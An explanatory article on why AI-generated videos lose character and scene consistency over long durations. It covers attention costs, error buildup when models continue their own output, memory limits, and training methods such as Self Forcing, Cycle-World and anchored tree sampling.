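# Keeping characters and scenes consistent in long AI-generated video

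## What does consistency mean in a long video, and why are generated clips still short?

A video generation model is a program that produces video, usually with sound, from a written description and often a few images or clips as guidance. Consistency means that the people, objects and places in the video keep their appearance from one moment to the next unless the story changes them. Film crews get much of this without effort, because the actor and the kitchen they are filming still exist between takes. A video model has to generate the actor's face and the kitchen wall again in every frame, and only its training and inputs determine what they should look like.

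Leading models in late 2026 make up to 15 or 30 seconds of video in one generation. A model's native clip length is the longest video it can make this way, without extending or editing it afterwards. At 24 frames per second, the standard rate in cinema, a 15-second clip has 360 frames, a ten-minute video has 14,400, and a 90-minute film has 129,600. To make a longer video, people have to continue a clip or join several together, which is when most of the problems with faces and places begin.

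### How a video diffusion model works

Most current video generators are diffusion models. Developers train one by adding a known amount of random noise to real clips and having a neural network estimate that noise from each noisy clip and its caption. The trained network can take footage at any noise level and make it slightly cleaner. To generate a new video, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often a few dozen times, removing part of the noise at each step until a video remains. The network receives the user's prompt at every step, which steers the result.

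Doing this on raw pixels would take a lot of computation. A 15-second clip at 1280 by 720 pixels contains about 332 million pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of nearly a billion numbers. So a separate network, an autoencoder, first compresses footage into a much smaller grid of numbers called the latent. The diffusion model works on the latent, and the autoencoder turns the finished latent back into pixels.

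Heavier compression reduces the computation needed to generate video, but too much of it harms quality. *A Survey on Long-Video Storytelling Generation*, a 2025 review of 32 papers by Elmoghany, Rossi and colleagues, describes LTX-Video, a model whose autoencoder compresses video by a factor of 192. It generates quickly, but it loses fine texture and subtle movement, and it can leave visible faults where things move fast. Fine texture helps make a face recognisable, so extra compression is a poor way to make videos longer if the aim is to keep a character looking the same.

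Attention is the part of the network that keeps a clip consistent. The model divides the latent into tokens, each covering a patch of the picture for a few frames. Attention lets every token draw information from every other token, across both the picture and time. The tokens that will become a face at second 14 therefore draw on the tokens for the same face at second 1. This happens at every denoising step, while both are still partly noise, so the two faces take shape together. Elmoghany and colleagues call this the one-shot approach because the model treats the whole video as a single block. They report that most video models use it and that it keeps content coherent across frames, but that its heavy demands on graphics processors limit clip length and resolution.

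### Why ten times the length needs a hundred times the attention

Suppose compression and the division into tokens together shrink the video by a factor of 16 in both width and height and by a factor of 4 in time, which are ordinary values for open models. A 1280 by 720 picture becomes a grid of 80 by 45, or 3,600 tokens. The 360 frames of a 15-second clip become 90 time steps, so the whole clip takes 90 × 3,600 = 324,000 tokens.

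With full attention, each token attends to all 324,000 tokens, so every attention layer handles 324,000², or about 105 billion, pairs of tokens at every denoising step. The number of pairs rises with the square of the number of tokens. A clip ten times longer, at 150 seconds, has 3.24 million tokens and about 10.5 trillion pairs, so it requires 100 times as much attention computation. A ten-minute video is 40 times the length of the original clip and requires 1,600 times as much, while a 90-minute film would require about 130,000 times as much.

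The other parts of the network process tokens one by one, and their computation grows only in proportion to length, so the total grows a little more slowly than these figures suggest. In a clip of this size, though, attention already accounts for most of the computation. Developers can reduce it by letting each token draw on only some of the others, but this may remove the links between distant moments that a long video needs to stay consistent.

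Long training footage is also scarce. Elmoghany and colleagues found that open datasets typically contain clips of only a few seconds and rarely label shot type, camera movement or background, and that licensing keeps companies from using many of them. Feature films are of limited help because editors cut every few seconds, so a two-hour film may contain hardly any unbroken takes of a minute or more. A model trained only on five-second clips has no example of someone leaving a room and returning a minute later to the same furniture.

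It is hard to know how much this holds back the largest companies. Google runs YouTube, and ByteDance and Kuaishou run two of China's biggest video platforms, so they probably have far more long footage than any open dataset contains. It is unclear how much of that footage has detailed descriptions.

### How long the clips are in late 2026

The 2025 survey put the state of the art at 5 to 16 seconds. Since then the upper end has roughly doubled.

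Google's clips are at the shorter end. Its documentation, *Gemini Omni Flash*, lists clips of 3 to 10 seconds at 24 frames per second for version 1.1 of the video model. On 5 November 2026, Google announced native 15-second generation and a 30% price cut (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Users can now choose any length from 3 to 15 seconds in one-second steps (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

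Several Chinese rivals make clips twice as long. On 31 July, ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced Seedance 2.5, which raised the limit for a single pass from 15 to 30 seconds. Kling 4.0, from Kuaishou's video subsidiary, has the same limit, as 杨 reported in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* in September. So does MAGI-2, which Sand.ai launched on 24 November. *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (Faisal, 2026) gives the model's frame rate as 25 per second, so a full clip has 750 frames.

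These limits are partly commercial choices. When the first Gemini Omni Flash came out in May 2026, The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* described its 10-second cap as a deployment decision, not a constraint of the model. That seems plausible, because Google later lengthened the clip and lowered the price in the same release, even though full attention over 15 seconds takes 2.25 times the computation of 10 seconds. It must have found savings elsewhere or accepted a thinner margin. Under the square law, each extra second takes more computation than the last, but there is no fixed ceiling, and native clips will probably keep getting longer. Even if they doubled again, to one minute, a 90-minute film would still need 90 clips.

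### Two routes to greater length

One way to exceed a model's native clip length is to extend a single video in chunks. The model takes the end of the existing footage as input, generates the next chunk, and repeats from the new ending. This is called autoregressive generation, and the resulting sequence is called a rollout.

Google sells a version of this in Omni 1.1. When extending a video, the model can analyse up to 10 seconds of earlier footage, while previous models used only the final second, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (August 2026). It adds 10 seconds at a time, up to a total of 40. Users can repeatedly extend Kling 4.0 videos to two minutes, and ByteDance advertises videos of several minutes from Seedance 2.5.

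Extending a video in steps is attractive because each extension takes the same amount of computation, however long the video already is. If full attention over a 10-second clip takes one unit of computation, an extension that reads 10 seconds and generates 10 more takes about four units, because it covers 20 seconds in all. A ten-minute video would need one initial clip and 59 extensions, or 237 units, compared with 3,600 for full attention over the whole ten minutes.

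The saving comes from leaving earlier footage out of the model's input. When the model makes seconds 30 to 40 of a video, its input goes back only to second 20. Suppose the camera passed a blue vase at second 5 and returns to the same shelf at second 35. Unless the user's prompt mentions the vase, the model has no record of it. Research systems have the same problem at the level of individual frames. FramePack, one of the methods that Elmoghany and colleagues describe, keeps the size of its input fixed by giving half the weight to the most recent frame, a quarter to the one before it and an eighth to the next. If the halving continues, the tenth frame back gets less than a thousandth of the weight.

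Another weakness of continuation is that the model works from its own output. MAGI-1, Sand.ai's earlier model, generates video in chunks of 24 frames, about a second each, and conditions each chunk on the denoised chunk before it. If the skin tone in one chunk is slightly wrong, the next chunk is generated from that mistake, and such errors can build up.

The other approach is to generate separate segments and edit them together. A segment may contain one shot, which is the stretch between two cuts, or several. The computation grows only in proportion to the video's length, the software can generate segments in parallel, and the user can replace a bad segment without affecting the others. But the segments share only what the user or the software supplies to each of them.

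Usually that means reference images, which are pictures of a character, object or place that every segment should match. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips in one request. Another method is to make the key pictures first. StoryDiffusion, also in the survey, breaks a story into short prompts, generates a still image for each, and fills in the motion between them. Elmoghany and colleagues credit this two-stage method with keeping the whole video consistent in meaning, but it takes longer and often needs a second model to make the stills.

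Reference images keep only the details they show consistent. If a production has pictures of the heroine's face and coat but none of the café's back wall, the model invents a different back wall for each segment set there. A 90-minute film made of 30-second segments has 180 of them, and somebody has to decide in advance which details matter enough to need a picture.

The longest advertised durations probably come from assembling separate segments. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI长视频时代来临* (2026) reported in October that the video platform Higgsfield had raised its limit from one minute to ten after connecting GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that can operate other software, including 3D modelling tools. Higgsfield credits that ability with keeping characters, scenes and details consistent. Ten minutes is 20 times the native length of Seedance or Kling, so the language model presumably coordinates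 many segments. A user can also easily combine the two routes by extending one segment a few times and then cutting to a new one.

### What goes wrong

A few kinds of failure recur, and they have different causes and remedies.

- *Loss of image quality* affects the whole picture. Colours become too strong or wash out, skin turns waxy and edges smear. It is typical of continued video, and Elmoghany and colleagues found that it accumulates in autoregressive methods beyond about 16 seconds.
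- *Changed identity* means that a character turns into someone slightly different. The jaw widens, the eyes change colour, a scar moves to the other cheek. It can creep in over a continued shot or appear all at once at a cut. Scenes with several characters are harder, since the model can also mix up their features.
- *Changed scene* is the same fault in a place. A door moves to another wall, or the afternoon light outside the window becomes morning.
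- *Forgotten objects* disappear while the camera is elsewhere. The vase on the shelf is an example. The picture may look perfect at every moment, and only a viewer who remembers the earlier shot will notice.
- *Repeated or stalled action* is a failure to move on. A woman lifts a cup, puts it down and lifts it again, or stands nearly still for a minute. Elmoghany and colleagues found that some methods reach 150 seconds but often fill them with redundant frames. Such a video can look very consistent, because so little in it changes.

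Researchers call gradual changes "drift" and the loss of details that are no longer in the model's inputs "forgetting". Google advertises Omni 1.2 Flash as having "less visual drift or morphing" than its older models, but does not promise that the problem is gone. ByteDance lists the stability of scenes with several interacting subjects as one area where Seedance 2.5 still needs to improve.

A consistent video can still include change. A character may put on new clothes the next morning, grow old or walk out into the rain. Some changes also need to last. If a window breaks in one scene, it should still be broken in the next, and a coat that got soaked a moment ago shouldn't be dry. A video that restores the window is inconsistent, even though the window looks as it did originally. Each scene should match the state of the story at that point, which may differ a good deal from the first frame.

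One of ByteDance's examples for Seedance 2.5 shows how much judgement it takes to decide whether a video is consistent. The prompt asks the model to continue an existing video for 30 seconds. A boy runs through a train carriage with a soccer ball, dashes out when the doors open, and crosses the platform into the street, where the man chasing him catches up and pats him on the head. The prompt calls for the changes in setting and in the boy's expression, but his face and clothes should stay the same. The ball is harder to judge because the prompt doesn't mention it again after the carriage. He could drop it on the platform in full view without making the video inconsistent, but it would be an error if the ball were simply missing when he reached the street. A program that only measured how much the frames differ would flag the change to the street and might well overlook the missing ball.

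## Why do errors build up when a model continues its own video?

A video model is trained to continue real footage, but in use it has to continue footage it generated itself, which always contains small mistakes. Researchers call this gap the train–test mismatch, or exposure bias, and it causes much of the drift in long continuous shots. When objects change after leaving the picture, the cause is different, and better training on the same inputs can't remove it.

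### Practising on real footage

The network learns to continue video by estimating the noise in one chunk of a real clip, say the fifth, given the four chunks before it. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two common versions of this training. In teacher forcing, the earlier chunks are clean, while in diffusion forcing, each has its own random amount of noise. In both cases, the earlier chunks come from real footage.

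A network trained on real footage learns to copy details from one frame to the next, because copying is usually correct. A woman's cheek, for example, almost always stays the same colour unless the light changes. The training footage contains no examples in which the right continuation is to undo a mistake in the previous frame.

Now suppose the model generates a new video, and in the first chunk the cheek comes out slightly too orange. No viewer would notice, but this chunk is part of the input for the second, so the model keeps the orange tint and adds another small error, perhaps a slightly wider jaw. The third chunk continues from both errors. *Long-Term Prediction of Natural Video Sequences with Robust Video Predictors* (2023) described the same problem in an earlier type of model, which treated its errors "as real features of the world". After enough chunks, the input no longer looks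 much like the training footage, and the model's estimates become less reliable in general. In the rollouts that *LongForcing* (2026) examines, the late frames have oversaturated colours and false fine detail.

Developers can't easily prevent this buildup by training a model on flawed footage paired with the correct continuation. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) explains that the usual training method needs a real continuation of the model's own frames, and none exists. Developers can get around this by judging whole generated videos instead of comparing single frames with real ones, but severe errors still return when a video runs past the length used in training.

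In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of flawed input. They took a noisy chunk from a video that had drifted and ran the same network on it twice, once with the drifted history and once with a clean one. Nothing else differed, so any difference in the output came from the history. About 95% of that difference stayed the same when they repeated the test with other random noise. This means a flawed history causes fairly predictable errors in the next chunk, and regenerating the chunk with a new random seed would probably give a similar error.

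This experiment used a version of Wan 2.1, a small open model. The model can make clean five-second clips when it generates all the frames together. But over 50 seconds, its image-quality score was 11.3 points lower for the whole video than for the first fifth. A small add-on trained only to cancel the effect of the drifted history reduced the drop to 1.65 points, which is good evidence that this history caused most of the drop.

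Removing the mismatch does not remove all drift. *Trajectory Forcing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings of colour shift and blurring in models that had trained on their own output. This training prepares a model for flawed input, but the model still makes some error in each chunk and can pass it on to the next.

### How fast can errors grow?

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TriTD*, derive an upper bound on the total error of a video made in chunks. They start with the error in a single chunk, e_c, where c is the chunk's number:

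e_c ≤ ε_c + L × e_(c−1)

Here ε_c is the new error that the model adds in chunk c. It is the error the model would make even with a perfect history, plus the extra error from the mismatch between training and use. L is the factor by which an error in one chunk can carry over into the next. The model partly corrects earlier errors if L is below 1 and makes them worse if L is above 1.

Applying this rule repeatedly shows what happens to one mistake. An error of size ε_1 in the first chunk can add L × ε_1 to the second, L² × ε_1 to the third, and so on until the last chunk, number C. The sum of these contributions gives each new error a weight:

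w_c = 1 + L + L² + … + L^(C−c) = (1 − L^(C−c+1)) / (1 − L)

The total error is at most the sum of w_c × ε_c over all chunks. When L is exactly 1, the fraction for w_c becomes zero divided by zero, so w_c is instead the number of chunks from c to the end. Early errors have the largest weights because they have the most chunks left to affect.

Take a video of 100 chunks. At seven chunks per five-second clip, as in *Clean Forcing*, it would last about 71 seconds.

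| L | Weight of an error in chunk 1 | Most it can add to chunk 100 | Bound on the total if every chunk adds 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10 | 0.00003 units | about 910 units |
| 1 | 100 | 1 unit | 5,050 units |
| 1.05 | about 2,600 | about 125 units | about 52,800 units |

With L = 1, the bound on the total grows roughly with the square of the video's length. The bound is 20,100 units for a video of 200 chunks, about four times the bound for 100. Wang, Shin and colleagues cite the same growth rate from a 2011 paper on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert and then must act in situations its own mistakes created.

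The table suggests that, for long videos, how a model handles inherited errors matters more than how much new error it adds. Halving every new error only halves the bound, while lowering L from 1.05 to 0.9 divides the bound by 58.

An upper bound is the largest the error could be under certain assumptions, and the actual error may be far smaller. Li and colleagues assume that L is the same for every chunk, that a single noise level can represent the mismatch, and that errors never cancel out. They use the bound to motivate a training method and do not estimate L for a real model. With L = 1.05, a ten-minute video of 840 chunks would give the first error a weight of more than a hundred quadrillion. This can't be a realistic forecast, because pixel values have a limited range. The bound also combines all errors into one number, so it doesn't show whether the video has picked up an orange tint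 or a character's face has changed.

### When the necessary information is missing

Even a model that made no visual errors could get a returning object wrong. In the earlier example of the vase on the shelf, it could draw a flawless vase and still lack the information that the vase should be blue.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models*, separate this problem from accumulated error. They measure how far the probability distribution of generated videos differs from that of real ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Their upper bound on this difference adds up several terms for each step of the rollout. Three of them concern denoising: the starting noise is only an approximation, the network's estimates are imperfect, and the software uses a limited number of steps. Models that generate a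 whole clip at once have these errors too. The remaining term occurs only in autoregressive generation, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues call it the memory bottleneck:

I(Output; Past | Input)

This is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much the past frames would tell you about the next ones if you already had everything in the model's input. If H stands for uncertainty, it can also be written as

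I(Output; Past | Input) = H(Output | Input) − H(Output | Input, Past)

One example comes from Oasis, a model that generates a playable world resembling Minecraft. When the player looked up at the sky and down again, part of a stone wall had become a shoreline. In another case, one lake had become two. The frames of the sky contained almost no information about the ground.

Suppose the only uncertainty is whether a door is red or blue, with equal chances. If the input shows only sky, the uncertainty is one bit. The past frames would remove it, so the memory term is also one bit. If the input still includes a frame with the door, or a prompt that mentions its colour, the term is zero. The term depends only on what real scenes look like and which parts of them the model receives, not on the quality of the network.

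An upper bound may contain a term only because the analysis is loose, and a better proof might remove it. So Wang, Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error, which no method can beat, in a simplified setting where past, input and output each take one of two values. The learner sees many pairs of past and input, and many pairs of input and output, but never all three together.

In the door example, the door might always keep its colour while the camera is on the sky, or it might always switch. Either way, half the clips that go from door to sky start with a red door, and half the clips that go from sky to door end with one. The pairs look the same in both cases, so a learner could not distinguish them even with a billion pairs. The theorem generalises this. Let s be the largest value allowed for the memory term. For any learning method, there is a case in which the KL divergence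 is at least s²/2 with a probability of at least one half, regardless of the amount of training data.

Better denoising therefore can't remove this error, because a denoiser can only use the information it receives. The proof covers a much simpler problem than real video, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues say the bound could be tighter, so it doesn't predict how often a real model will get a door wrong. They also prove that adding information about the past to the input never increases the memory term and may reduce it.

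Their experiments in DMLab, a 3D maze environment, fit this account. They gave models recorded footage of a maze and tested whether the generated frames reproduced the right wall colours, floor colours and pictures. A model with a memory of 16 frames succeeded 52% of the time for scenes within that range, 3% for scenes 16 to 48 frames back, and never for older ones. With a memory of 112 frames, the rates were 48%, 28% and 23%. But another design, which fed in the same 112 frames through a separate attention step, failed every time, so a model needs both the right information in its input and a network that can use it.

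Accumulated error and missing information often look different on screen. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of memory in video generation, distinguishes appearance drift, in which something changes while it is still visible, from entity forgetting, in which something leaves view and comes back altered or duplicated, or doesn't come back at all. Accumulated error is probably the cause when a face slowly changes during a close-up, but missing information is more likely if the face changes while the character is behind a pillar.

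### Treating both causes in one system

In *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found both problems in a version of Wan 2.1 that extends video clip by clip. Each denoising step gives an estimate of the finished clip, and the final result is a weighted average of these estimates. This let them decode each estimate separately and see where the faults came from.

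The early steps settle the broad layout and colours, and the late steps add fine texture. The middle estimates looked clean, and most of the visible damage came from the late steps. Chang and colleagues think the late steps also reproduce noise too faint to matter in a short clip. The next clip continues from that noise and amplifies it, until the picture becomes too sharp and saturated.

The model also receives only the end of the previous clip. If a girl has her back to the camera there, the model has no image of her face to work from and has to invent one when she turns round. Accumulated errors are also harder to correct, because the model has no earlier, cleaner picture to compare against.

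To deal with the noise, the researchers changed how the software combines the estimates. It leaves out the late steps, which removes much of the damage but also some sharpness. It also leaves out the earliest steps, so that fine detail makes up a larger share of what remains. This needs no extra training. To deal with the missing information, they trained the model to use stored attention data (a KV cache) from up to five earlier clips. The software chooses the clips whose prompts are most similar to the current one.

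| Version | Subject consistency | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.705 | 0.587 |
| New way of combining steps only | 0.781 | 0.620 |
| Both changes | 0.946 | 0.662 |

The cache accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in subject consistency, a measure of how similar the main subject looks from frame to frame. Each change improved both scores, so the two problems are partly linked in practice.

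Chang and colleagues also made three-minute videos. With the two changes, image quality fell from 0.667 in the first 30 seconds to 0.614 in the last 30, a loss of 8%. Without them, it fell from 0.609 to 0.308, a loss of about half. The changes greatly reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it, although the paper's title might suggest they did. The drop between the last two half-minutes was also twice as large as any earlier one, so it would be risky to assume that quality holds up for ten minutes. The test measured only image quality, so it doesn't show whether the characters still had the same faces at the end.

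### Why the remedies can conflict

Reducing accumulated error requires a model that makes fewer mistakes and corrects the ones it inherits, while missing information has to be supplied through better inputs. Training a model to withstand its own errors won't help it reproduce the colour of a door that is no longer in its input, and a longer memory won't stop it from tinting a cheek orange. Cutting to a new shot made from clean reference images removes accumulated errors but can still leave information missing.

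Reducing forgetting can make error buildup worse, and reducing error buildup can make forgetting worse. Zhang and Agrawala (2025) describe this dilemma in *Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation*, which introduced FramePack. A model that relies heavily on earlier frames remembers more, but it also copies more of their errors. Adding noise to those frames makes the model depend on them less, which slows the spread of errors but hides details it may need. In the bound, a model that ignored its history completely would have an L of zero, but every chunk would start an unrelated scene.

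Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this conflict in the maze. They compressed 48 past frames into memories of different sizes. The average rate of correct recall over those frames was 37% with the largest memory and 25% with the smallest. But the similarity between generated and real footage also fell faster with the largest memory, by 3.8 decibels over about 60 frames, compared with 2.4 for the smallest. The researchers suggest that a model that takes more information from past frames also takes in more of their noise.

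The results from Chang and colleagues are more encouraging, since adding the cache improved both consistency and image quality. This may be partly because, when two earlier clips match the current prompt about equally well, their software picks the older one, which has usually accumulated fewer errors.

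## Can a model be trained to withstand its own errors?

The most direct way to fix the train–test mismatch is to train a model on its own output. This works well up to about the length of video used in training, which researchers have raised from five seconds to a few minutes since 2025. Other researchers have changed the order in which a model generates frames, so that errors have fewer chances to spread.

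### Practising on self-generated video

For Self Forcing, Huang and colleagues converted the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 to generate video in chunks. In each round of training, the model generates a whole five-second clip from a prompt, continuing from its own earlier chunks as it would in use. The software then evaluates the finished clip and adjusts the model.

No real video matches the clip frame by frame, so the main version of Self Forcing uses distribution matching distillation, which compares the student (the model in training) with a teacher (a frozen video model that stands in for real footage). The software adds noise to the student's clip and passes it to the teacher and to a third network, the critic, which keeps training on the student's latest clips. Both estimate how the noisy clip would have to change to look more like the footage they learned from. The student's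 correction follows the difference between the two estimates:

correction to the clip ∝ s_teacher − s_critic

Suppose the student's clips tend to be too orange. The critic has been trained on those clips, so its estimate includes the tint, while the teacher's estimate is closer to natural skin tones. The difference between the two estimates pushes the student away from orange. If the student's clips had the same distribution as the teacher's, the estimates would match and there would be no correction. This version of the training needs prompts but no video footage.

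Tracing how every calculation in a rollout affected the result would take too much memory. Huang and colleagues therefore use only four denoising steps per chunk, trace only one, chosen at random, and never trace back into earlier chunks. Training takes about an hour and a half on 64 H100 graphics processors.

Self Forcing scored 84.31 on VBench, a benchmark that combines automatic measures of image quality, motion, consistency and match to the prompt. The original Wan model scored 84.26, and CausVid, an earlier chunk-by-chunk version of it, scored 81.20. Huang and colleagues also shortened the chunks from three latent frames to one, so the model had to continue its own output three times as often. Two comparison models that had the same four-step design but were trained on real history lost 2.2 and 4.2 points. Self Forcing lost 0.05, which is good evidence that training a model on its own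 output works, at least within five seconds.

Self Forcing helps much less with longer videos. *Cycle-World* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its VBench score falls to 71.86 at 60 seconds. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) reports that its motion score falls from 44.58 for 30-second videos to 29.61 for 240-second ones because the picture increasingly freezes. Training covered only the first five seconds of a rollout, so it didn't include the kinds of error that appear at second 40.

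The shortcut that saves memory may also be part of the problem. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains that training treats the earlier chunks as fixed when it adjusts the current one. The model learns to continue as well as it can from a flawed history, but training doesn't correct it for damage that the current chunk causes in later ones. In terms of the error bound in the previous section, this probably reduces how much of an inherited error the model passes on, without teaching it which of its own small errors will do the most harm.

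### Correcting long videos five seconds at a time

*Self-Forcing++* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains on longer practice videos with the same small Wan model as teacher, even though that model can only handle about five seconds. This can work because any five seconds of a good long video should also look like a good short video.

The student first generates a video of up to 100 seconds, including whatever fading and freezing it falls into. The software then picks a random five-second window, with every starting point equally likely, and adds noise to it:

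noisy window = (1 − σ) × window + σ × random noise

Here σ sets the amount of noise. The teacher and the critic evaluate this noisy window as in Self Forcing, and the student learns from the difference. Because the window keeps part of its original content, the correction still fits the surrounding video. If the process started from pure noise, the teacher would evaluate an unrelated clip. In an optional last stage, reinforcement learning rewards smooth motion, which reduces sudden jumps.

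Cui and colleagues compared the result with Self Forcing and with SkyReels-V2, another autoregressive model, on 128 prompts.

| Model | Stability, 50 s | Stability, 100 s | Motion, 50 s | Motion, 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 40.12 | 32.03 | 34.35 | 26.41 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 60.41 | 56.72 | 39.15 | 38.75 |
| Self-Forcing++ | 90.94 | 84.22 | 55.36 | 54.12 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, gave the stability scores. Cui and colleagues designed the measure it used because they think the usual frame-quality scores can favour overexposed images. On the usual score, Self Forcing was slightly ahead at 50 seconds, with 61.06 against 60.82.

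Training on the later parts of a video seems to matter most. Doubling the training length alone, from five seconds to ten, raised stability at 50 seconds from 40 to 51. With long rollouts, stability reached 86 when the training windows came mostly from the early part, and 91, with more motion, when they were chosen uniformly. The training took about 48 days of H100 time, roughly twelve times as much as a Self Forcing run.

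With up to 25 times the training budget, the model reached 4 minutes 15 seconds. It stops there because the base model labels each frame with a position in time, and Cui and colleagues had used 99.9% of the available labels. *LoL* (2026) passed this limit with 12-hour videos, each from a single prompt, including one of drifting jellyfish and one of a flight over snowy mountains. Consistency is easier to maintain in these scenes because no particular jellyfish or ridge has to come back looking the same.

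The four-minute examples are continuous scenes too, such as an elephant walking across a savannah or a volcano erupting. On their project page, Cui and colleagues list several remaining faults. Objects can change after being hidden for a while, and in very long videos even visible objects may slowly change. The model also can't yet make good videos with several events. The first fault is the missing-information problem from the previous section, and a five-second teacher can't detect it. If a red door disappears behind a tree at second 10 and comes back blue at second 40, every five-second window may still look normal.

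Another option is to guide the student over a longer stretch of video. *LongTake* (2026) does this for up to 30 seconds and tests the model at 60 seconds. In one example, a dog kept its appearance for the full minute, while one competing model produced false colours and another duplicated the dog.

### Storing errors and using them again

Researchers can also bring the model's errors into ordinary training on real footage. *Stable Video Infinity* (2025) gets round the lack of a correct continuation by starting with a clean clip, whose right answer is known, and adding errors that the model made earlier. The procedure is a loop:

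1. Take a clean training input and add stored errors to it.
2. Train the model to predict a denoising direction that also cancels the added errors.
3. Estimate the model's new errors with a single-step approximation, without running the full generation process.
4. Store these errors in a memory and choose some of them for later inputs.

This gives the model examples in which the right continuation undoes a mistake. If an earlier error made a cheek too orange, the training can add a similar tint to a real clip and reward the model for restoring the skin tone. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks, covering long, ultra-long and conditional generation. But the added errors are only estimates, and after several minutes of real use, errors may have combined in ways that the memory doesn't contain.

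### Can the video be predicted backwards?

Cycle-World adds a test of whether each chunk fits the one before it. Su and colleagues train a second network to work backwards, reconstructing the previous chunk from the current one. If a cup vanishes between chunks for no reason, the current chunk may contain too little information to put it back, so the reconstruction will be poor. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, becomes

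total loss = forward loss + λ × (previous chunk − backward reconstruction)²

The forward loss comes from Self Forcing, and λ sets the weight of the new test. Both networks work on latents, so the software doesn't have to decode the video, reverse it and compress it again.

The backward network is also useful during generation. At some early denoising steps, the software measures how badly this network reconstructs the previous chunk, then adjusts the current latent to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this a few times before storing the current chunk as history. Other models can use this correction without retraining if they share the same autoencoder. But each round runs both networks again, so the correction must slow generation.

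Su and colleagues support the idea with a bound on e_c, the error in chunk c:

e_c ≤ K × (d_c + e_(c−1) + r)

Here d_c is the mismatch between the previous chunk and its reconstruction, and r is the backward network's own error on real footage. K limits how much the backward network can shrink the difference between two chunks. The reconstructions made from them must differ by at least 1/K as much as the chunks do.

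The training reduces d_c but doesn't directly reduce K. At seven chunks per five seconds, a 60-second video has 84 chunks. If K is 1.05 and d_c + r is one unit in every chunk, the bound on the last chunk's error is about 1,240 units. Halving d_c would at most halve the bound, which would still grow with the video's length. The bound also includes the previous chunk's error, e_(c−1), because the test compares the current chunk with a generated one that may already have drifted. A video that becomes slightly more orange in every chunk could pass the test each time.

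The method relies on natural video being reversible, which it often isn't. Once an actor has walked out of the frame, the next chunk may contain no trace of him, and no network could reliably reconstruct him from it. A strong penalty might even make the model less likely to show people leaving.

Su and colleagues compared Cycle-World with several other 1.3-billion-parameter models, including LongLive, which trains on long self-generated sequences, and Context Forcing, a method from early 2026. These are their total VBench scores:

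| Model | 5 s | 60 s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 84.31 | 71.86 | 12.45 |
| Rolling Forcing | 81.22 | 79.31 | 1.91 |
| LongLive | 83.72 | 82.62 | 1.10 |
| Context Forcing | 83.44 | 82.45 | 0.99 |
| Cycle-World | 84.36 | 82.88 | 1.48 |

Cycle-World has the highest total score at both lengths, but its score drops more than those of LongLive and Context Forcing as the video gets longer. Its lead over LongLive shrinks from 0.64 points to 0.26, although according to the theory it should grow. LongLive also scores slightly higher on visual quality at 60 seconds (84.53 against 84.39). So the backward test helps a little overall, but these scores don't show that it slows drift better than the strongest existing methods.

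The evidence for more believable physics is stronger. Cycle-World scored 69.40 on a test of physical common sense, compared with 61.94 for LongLive, and most of the gain came from training with the backward network. But the same scores appear in a test of individual components on five-second clips, so they probably don't measure how well objects persist over a minute. For longer videos, that component test includes only example frames from 30-second clips.

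### Learning from long footage as well

Most of these methods depend on knowledge of short clips, which can't show how a minute-long scene should develop. *Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking* (February 2026) trains a model to learn long-range structure from the small supply of long real videos and local detail from a teacher model for short videos.

The title refers to how two kinds of training treat uncertainty. Suppose a man turns left at a corner in half of the matching clips and right in the other half. If a model must give a single estimate and is trained to minimise squared error, its best estimate is the average, a faint man going both ways, which is called mean seeking. Diffusion models avoid most of this blur by denoising in many steps, but fine detail can still suffer when there is little training data.

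Distribution matching against a teacher is mode seeking, meaning that it heavily penalises results that are unlikely under the teacher, such as the blurred man, but hardly penalises the student for always choosing left. The results are sharp but may be less varied. It makes sense to use each kind of training where it works best, because a few long videos can teach a model how scenes unfold even if they are too few to teach it to render skin, cloth and water. The long videos still have to show relevant scenes, since long drone flights would teach a model little about a conversation in a kitchen.

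### Fixing distant frames first

All the methods so far, apart from joint training on long footage, generate the chunks in order. *Goodbye Drift* (Bendel, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduces Anchored Tree Sampling, which instead starts by making a few widely spaced frames, called anchors, across the whole video in a single call to the model. Further calls add anchors between them until the gaps are short enough, and the last round fills each gap with continuous video that has to match the anchors at both ends.

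A 30-minute video at 16 frames per second has 28,800 frames. The Wan model in this experiment can make 81 frames at a time, so ordinary continuation takes at least 356 steps in a row. If the first call instead divides the video into 20 intervals and the next round divides each of those into 20, the model can fill the remaining 400 gaps of 72 frames in a third round.

An error can then pass through only three rounds instead of 356. If the cheek turns slightly orange in the middle of one gap, the next anchor restores its colour, and the neighbouring gap starts from that anchor rather than from the orange frames. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length, so a video 20 times longer would need only one more round. The software can also fill all the gaps in a round at the same time. With eight graphics processors, Bendel and colleagues made a 2,000-second video 5.3 times faster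 than the quickest ordinary method.

This order rules out live generation in the usual sense. The first call makes frames from the end of the video, so what happens there must be decided in advance. A player in a generated game could not turn left at minute 20 if the anchors already showed the street on the right.

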